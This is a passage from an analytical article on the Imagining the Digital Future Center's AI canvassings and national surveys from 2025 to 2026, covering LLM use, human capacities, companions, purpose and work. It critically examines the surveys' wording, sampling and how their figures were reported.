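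The two documents also differ on the share of people who thought AI systems' political answers were mostly biased against Democrats, which is 25% in the topline and 18% in the report. The lower figure fits the party breakdown better, since 23% of Republicans and 14% of Democrats held this view. Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to see bias against Republicans (36% to 15%). But more than half of all respondents had no opinion on whether the systems were fair to either party.

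Neither candidate had a clear advantage on AI. Asked who would do a better job of dealing with its development, 24% of respondents chose Joe Biden and 22% Donald Trump, while 29% said neither and 23% weren't sure. The margin of error on the gap between the candidates is about 4.3 points, larger than on either one's share alone, so Biden's two-point lead could easily be due to chance.

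## Canvassings and public surveys, 2025 to 2026

After the election survey, the center canvassed experts each winter and polled the public in between. From March 2025 to October 2026, it published two canvassings and five national surveys. Most were about how AI affects people's minds, relationships and work.

### Who used language models in January 2025

The first survey was about large language models (LLMs), AI systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude that are trained on text and answer in ordinary language. From January 21 to 23, 2025, the polling company SSRS screened 939 American adults from its probability-based panel and interviewed the 500 who used LLMs. The main finding was that 52% of adults used them.

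The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Close encounters of the AI kind* (2025) asked adults whether they "ever use" LLMs. According to its topline, only 27% used them several times a week or more, and 25% used them less often.

The center gives a margin of error of 3.2 points for the 52%, which is the simple formula's result for 939 people, without adjusting for weighting. For the 500 users, the center adjusted for weighting with a design effect of 1.37 and got 5.1 points. The same design effect would raise the margin on the 52% to about 3.7 points.

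About half of the users (51%) said they used LLMs mainly for informal learning and planning, 24% mainly for work, and 9% mainly for conversation and companionship. Nearly half (49%) thought the models were smarter than themselves, and 54% said LLMs had improved their productivity. Among the half of users whom SSRS asked, 23% said they had made a significant mistake or bad decision because they relied on wrong information from an LLM.

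### "Being Human in 2035"

The 18th canvassing was open from December 27, 2024, to February 1, 2025, and Elon published the results on April 2. The center invited more than 2,000 people, including over 1,000 it had added to its database in the previous four months. At least one question was answered by 301 people, and 191 gave written answers. Each multiple-choice question received about 250 to 260 answers, according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Being Human in 2035*.

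Rainie and Anderson asked how dealing with AI would change "the essence of being human" over the next decade. Half of the respondents expected changes for better and worse in fairly equal measure, 23% expected changes mostly for the worse, and 16% mostly for the better. Sixty-one percent thought the changes would be "deep and meaningful" or "fundamental, revolutionary."

For its report *Experts' views on being human in 2035* (2025), the Imagining the Digital Future Center asked experts about 12 capacities, from empathy to creativity. On nine of them, more respondents expected mostly negative change than mostly positive change. The report attributes this view to "most of these experts," but no more than 50% expected mostly negative change in any capacity, and the share for metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking) was 36%.

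The written answers explain some of the worries. Many respondents believed that people already prefer shortcuts to deep thinking and that AI would make this worse. Respondents worried about social intelligence asked why anyone would put up with the work of a human relationship when they could have an attentive machine with no needs. On agency, many said that AI makes people feel more in control while steering their decisions to suit someone else. The optimists expected AI to take over minor tasks and free people to think about more important ones.

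The wording of the essay prompt was slanted towards worry. The prompt asked whether people's "deepening partnership with and dependence upon AI" would change being human for better or worse, which presupposed that people would become more dependent. Respondents who doubted this had to dispute the premise before they could answer.

In April 2025 the Pew Research Center published a survey of AI experts that it conducted without Elon. Pew invited people living in the United States who had written or presented work at AI conferences in 2023 or 2024, and about 1,000 answered. Elon still compiled its own list of invitees, who could pass the link on. Another researcher could roughly rebuild Pew's list from conference programs but could not rebuild Elon's. Respondents to both surveys chose whether to reply, so neither set of results represents all AI experts.

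The two groups of experts also seem to have had different outlooks. In Pew's survey, 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The questions were too different to compare these figures directly with the 16% in Elon's canvassing, but the contrast suggests that the choice of experts strongly affects the results. Elon's broader list is defensible for this subject, since people who build AI have no special authority on empathy or the meaning of life.

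### The public's answers on the same capacities

From July 17 to 20, 2025, SSRS asked 1,005 adults the questions about the 12 capacities. The survey had a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. The table compares the adults' answers, from the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Methodology and topline findings* (2025), with the experts' answers from the previous winter.

| Capacity by 2035 | Experts: more negative | Experts: more positive | Public: more negative | Public: more positive |
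| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thinking deeply about complex concepts | 50% | 21% | 53% | 14% |
| Social and emotional intelligence | 50% | 14% | 55% | 9% |
| Confidence in own abilities | 48% | 16% | 43% | 17% |
| Trust in shared values and norms | 48% | 10% | 41% | 9% |
| Mental well-being | 45% | 14% | 42% | 12% |
| Empathy and moral judgment | 45% | 12% | 49% | 8% |
| Individual agency | 44% | 29% | 49% | 11% |
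| Identity, meaning and purpose | 39% | 18% | 42% | 9% |
| Metacognition | 36% | 27% | 53% | 10% |
| Decision-making and problem-solving | 30% | 40% | 48% | 16% |
| Innovative thinking and creativity | 30% | 39% | 45% | 17% |
| Curiosity and capacity to learn | 29% | 42% | 38% | 24% |

This comparison is better than the one in the 2040 study because both groups could answer "I don't know." Between 10% and 15% of the public did so on each item, compared with 2% to 7% of the experts. Excluding those answers widens the gap on decision-making, with 31% of experts and 53% of the public expecting mostly negative change. On trust in shared values, where the experts looked more pessimistic, the gap shrinks from seven points to about three.

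The two groups largely agreed about feelings and relationships but disagreed about intellectual skills. People who use AI in professional work may have seen it help them solve problems and learn, but education may also explain part of the gap, as in the 2040 study.

According to Elon University's news release, *Poll*, more than half of adults expected AI to have "significant impacts" on human capacities. This matches the 52% who expected considerable or dramatic change of any kind. The Imagining the Digital Future Center later misdescribed this main result in its list of reports, saying that more than half expected a "significant negative impact." The public leaned negative on all 12 capacities, but negative answers exceeded 50% on only three.

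Elon presented the poll on September 17, 2025, at "The Human Edge," a conference in Durham that it hosted with RTI International, a North Carolina research institute. One aim of the conference was to develop a shared research agenda. Elon's other main partner was the American Association of Colleges and Universities (AAC&U). In January 2025, Elon and AAC&U published a survey of higher education leaders on how their institutions were handling AI. In May, they issued a new edition of their free student guide to AI, with advice on coursework and careers. By August, 4,000 colleges, schools and other organizations had adopted the guide, according to Elon. These projects put into practice the Kyoto statement's call for universities to teach people about AI.

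### From predictions to institutions

The center doubled its invitations to more than 4,000 for the next canvassing, which ran from December 26, 2025, to February 12, 2026. In the previous six months it had added 2,000 people to its list, including AI executives, researchers and critics, and specialists in resilience. In all, 386 people responded, only 85 more than the year before, and the response rate fell from at most 15% to under 10%. Around 250 respondents gave written answers, including more than 160 who wrote detailed essays.

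Respondents still made forecasts in the multiple-choice questions. Most (82%) said AI would play a "significantly larger role" in daily life and key systems within ten years, and only 1% said it never would, but this is a weak claim. More strikingly, 56% expected AI by then to "influence, guide or control" most or nearly all human activity and decisions. Because that wording combines influence with control, people could have chosen the same answer whether they expected shoppers to ask a chatbot before most purchases or machines to run the government.

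The main change was in the essay prompt. In earlier years respondents had described the future and its dangers. This time Anderson and Rainie asked which capacities people should cultivate, which practices and resources would help, and "what actions must we take right now." Rainie told Elon News Network that people already knew about the rising concern over AI, so the center looked for a more constructive approach and "began to ask about solutions." He also said that society would have to rebuild institutions that people no longer trust, because AI would create so many new problems for those institutions to handle.

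The result was what Anderson and Rainie (2026), in *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, called an "institutions-first" agenda. The argument is that individual grit can't protect people from systems that sort job applications, approve loans and choose what they read, because no individual can inspect or change those systems. The proposals, each from some share of the essayists, included:

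- Governments should require independent safety audits before release, set legal "red lines" and give people a way to contest automated decisions.
- AI developers should stop designing for attention and build in pauses that make human overseers think.
- Employers should use AI to support workers instead of replacing them, and keep some areas of work for humans only.
- Schools should teach "existential literacy," which includes understanding how technology shapes people's goals and identities.
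- Communities should form citizen assemblies and support places where people can live without algorithms.

A canvassing is better suited to collecting proposals than to forecasting, because a good proposal for auditing AI is useful even if the person who made it represents nobody else. But Anderson and Rainie did not rank the proposals or say how many people supported each, so the long list gives a legislator little idea of where to start.

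They also wrote that the "vast majority" of respondents said humanity needs a highly coordinated resilience infrastructure. None of the published multiple-choice questions covered this, so the claim must rest on the essays. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements* reports that little more than 200 of the 386 respondents wrote something that addressed the essay prompt. Even if all of them had called for such an infrastructure, they would be only slightly more than half of the respondents. Respondents were also asked what people must do to strengthen resilience, so it is not surprising that they proposed actions.

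The summary of the numbers also emphasized worry. Under the label "resilience worries," Anderson and Rainie first reported that 45% of respondents expected people to be only a little resilient or not resilient at all, then that "about half" expected more resilience, which was 53% in the topline. They also wrote that 13% thought the larger role for AI was 20 to 30 years away, but those respondents had chosen 10 to 20 years.

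Resilience was an ambiguous thing to forecast. Many essayists expected most people to accept AI's influence passively and feel no need for resilience. Alf Rehn, a professor at the University of Southern Denmark, warned of a resilience that "looks like stability but is actually surrender" (Elon University's *Building Human Resilience for the Age of AI*). A respondent who shared that fear could have answered either "very resilient," because people would cope, or "not at all," because they would have given in.

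Some respondents rejected the framing. David Scott Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, argued that reducing the risk of extinction should come first, since resilience is worthless if humanity dies out. Mikhail Samin, co-founder of the AI Governance and Safety Institute, expected that people would "stop existing." By contrast, the policy expert Adam Thierer thought adapting to AI would be humanity's "finest moment." The report includes all three views, but they are hard to fit into an agenda for institutions.

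The center had also asked what share of people would master each of eight dimensions of resilience, such as emotional steadiness and career adaptability. It published the question but not the answers, explaining that the essays had not addressed those dimensions. That justifies leaving the answers out of the discussion of the essays, but not out of the topline, where they would have shown which kinds of resilience the experts thought most at risk.

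### Companions and purpose, May 2026

Two surveys followed in the same week of May 2026. The center and the Elon Poll produced the one on AI companions, and three Washington Post journalists helped with the questionnaire. YouGov interviewed 4,268 online adults from May 18 to 22, matched them down to a sample of 4,031, and selected from that sample 1,000 who used AI for emotional or social purposes. After weighting, people who used AI in these ways made up 27% of adults who use the internet.

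People sign up for YouGov's panel rather than being randomly selected. To correct for this, the company chooses respondents who resemble the population in age, sex, race and education, then weights their answers further, including by their 2024 vote. This can work well, but the result depends on those adjustments. The published margin of 3.68 points is therefore less meaningful than the margins for SSRS's surveys, and it applies to the 1,000 companion users, not to the 27%.

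Elon University (2026) described the 27% of online adults classed as companion users as having "significant" emotional or social interactions with LLMs, but the screening was looser than that suggests. A table in *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) shows that 30% of people who used chatbots only a few times a year counted as companion users. About a third of all companion users, or roughly 9% of online adults, considered their bot a friend, which is closer to what most people would understand by an AI companion.

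The other survey, conducted from May 14 to 18 among 1,505 adults, followed up on the April canvassing. In the main result, 64% agreed that AI would undermine people's sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks. The other 36% chose the opposite statement, that AI would free people from most routine tasks and let them find greater purpose. The published results include no middle answer or "don't know."

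In July 2025, only 42% expected mostly negative change in identity, meaning and purpose, and 9% expected mostly positive change, but respondents could also say that the good and bad would balance out, that nothing would change or that they didn't know. The rise from 42% to 64% is therefore not evidence that the public became more pessimistic. Both 2026 statements also assume that AI will take over many tasks, which some respondents may have doubted.

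On its web page for the survey *Human Purpose in Peril* (2026), the Imagining the Digital Future Center further overstated the 64% result, writing that nearly two-thirds of adults thought AI likely to "seriously diminish" purpose, agency and thinking. The statement they agreed with covered only purpose and meaning. Fifty-five percent were not confident that people would retain the ability to think critically.

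LLM users were more positive about AI's effects on themselves. In *Human Purpose in Peril*, Rainie and Anderson (2026) report that 42% of users thought AI had improved their critical thinking and 8% thought it had made it worse. These are self-assessments, and someone whose thinking had declined might not notice.

The survey also tested the institutions-first idea on the public. Adults had the most confidence in technology companies, which 39% expected to be extremely or very effective in helping people adapt, followed by colleges and universities at 34%. Far fewer expected this of governments, courts or religious institutions. Many of the experts wanted governments to restrain technology companies, but the public has more confidence in the companies than in governments.

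### Did weekly use rise from 52% to 65%?

Rainie and Anderson write that 65% of American adults had used an LLM in the past week, "up from 52% in early 2025." But the 52% is the share who had ever used one, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

A fairer starting point is the 27% who used them at least several times a week in January 2025. Some of the 25% who used them less often would also have used them in any given week, so the past-week figure was between 27% and 52%. Weekly use therefore probably rose by 13 to 38 points, and the center's mistaken comparison gives the smallest rise in that range.

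The 65% probably comes from SSRS's commercial tracking service. *AI Usage in America* (SSRS, 2026) reports the same percentage for the same dates, with results for the same seven chatbots. SSRS asks about past-week use twice a month, so its own series would give a cleaner trend. Naming chatbots in the question may also remind people of uses they would otherwise forget, which would raise the 2026 figure slightly.

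Other changes were small. The share of users who thought AI was smarter than they were rose from 49% to 56%, only slightly more than chance could explain. The shares who had felt lazy (50% and 51%) or manipulated (21% and 22%) hardly changed.

### Work, and the missing computational analysis

The Imagining the Digital Future Center's latest report, *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age*, came out on October 13, 2026. In this national survey, 83% of adults expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, 68% expected most jobs to pay too little for a decent life, and 65% agreed that less meaningful work would take away people's purpose and dignity.

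People who had used an LLM in the previous week were almost as worried about jobs, with 80% expecting a net loss. In January 2025, 59% of the LLM users asked thought it likely that AI would cause a significant net loss of jobs. The question wording and the definition of a user differed, so the 21-point gap only weakly suggests that concern has grown.

Workers again rated their own prospects above other people's. Half were highly confident that they could adapt their skills for their current job, and 40% were highly confident that they would control their career path. Overall, though, they predicted that most workers would have little control over their futures. Only 11% were highly confident that government agencies would help if AI significantly affected their jobs.

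In October 2026, the center's list of reports contained canvassings and polls but no computational analysis, the third kind of study that Rainie promised in the 2024 brochure. The list is incomplete, however, as it omits the 2024 election survey. The closest the center came to such an analysis was in the 2026 canvassing, for which Anderson and Rainie asked LLMs to suggest themes in more than 300 pages of answers. They wrote that the models made "no substantial contributions" but were somewhat helpful in sparking their own thinking.
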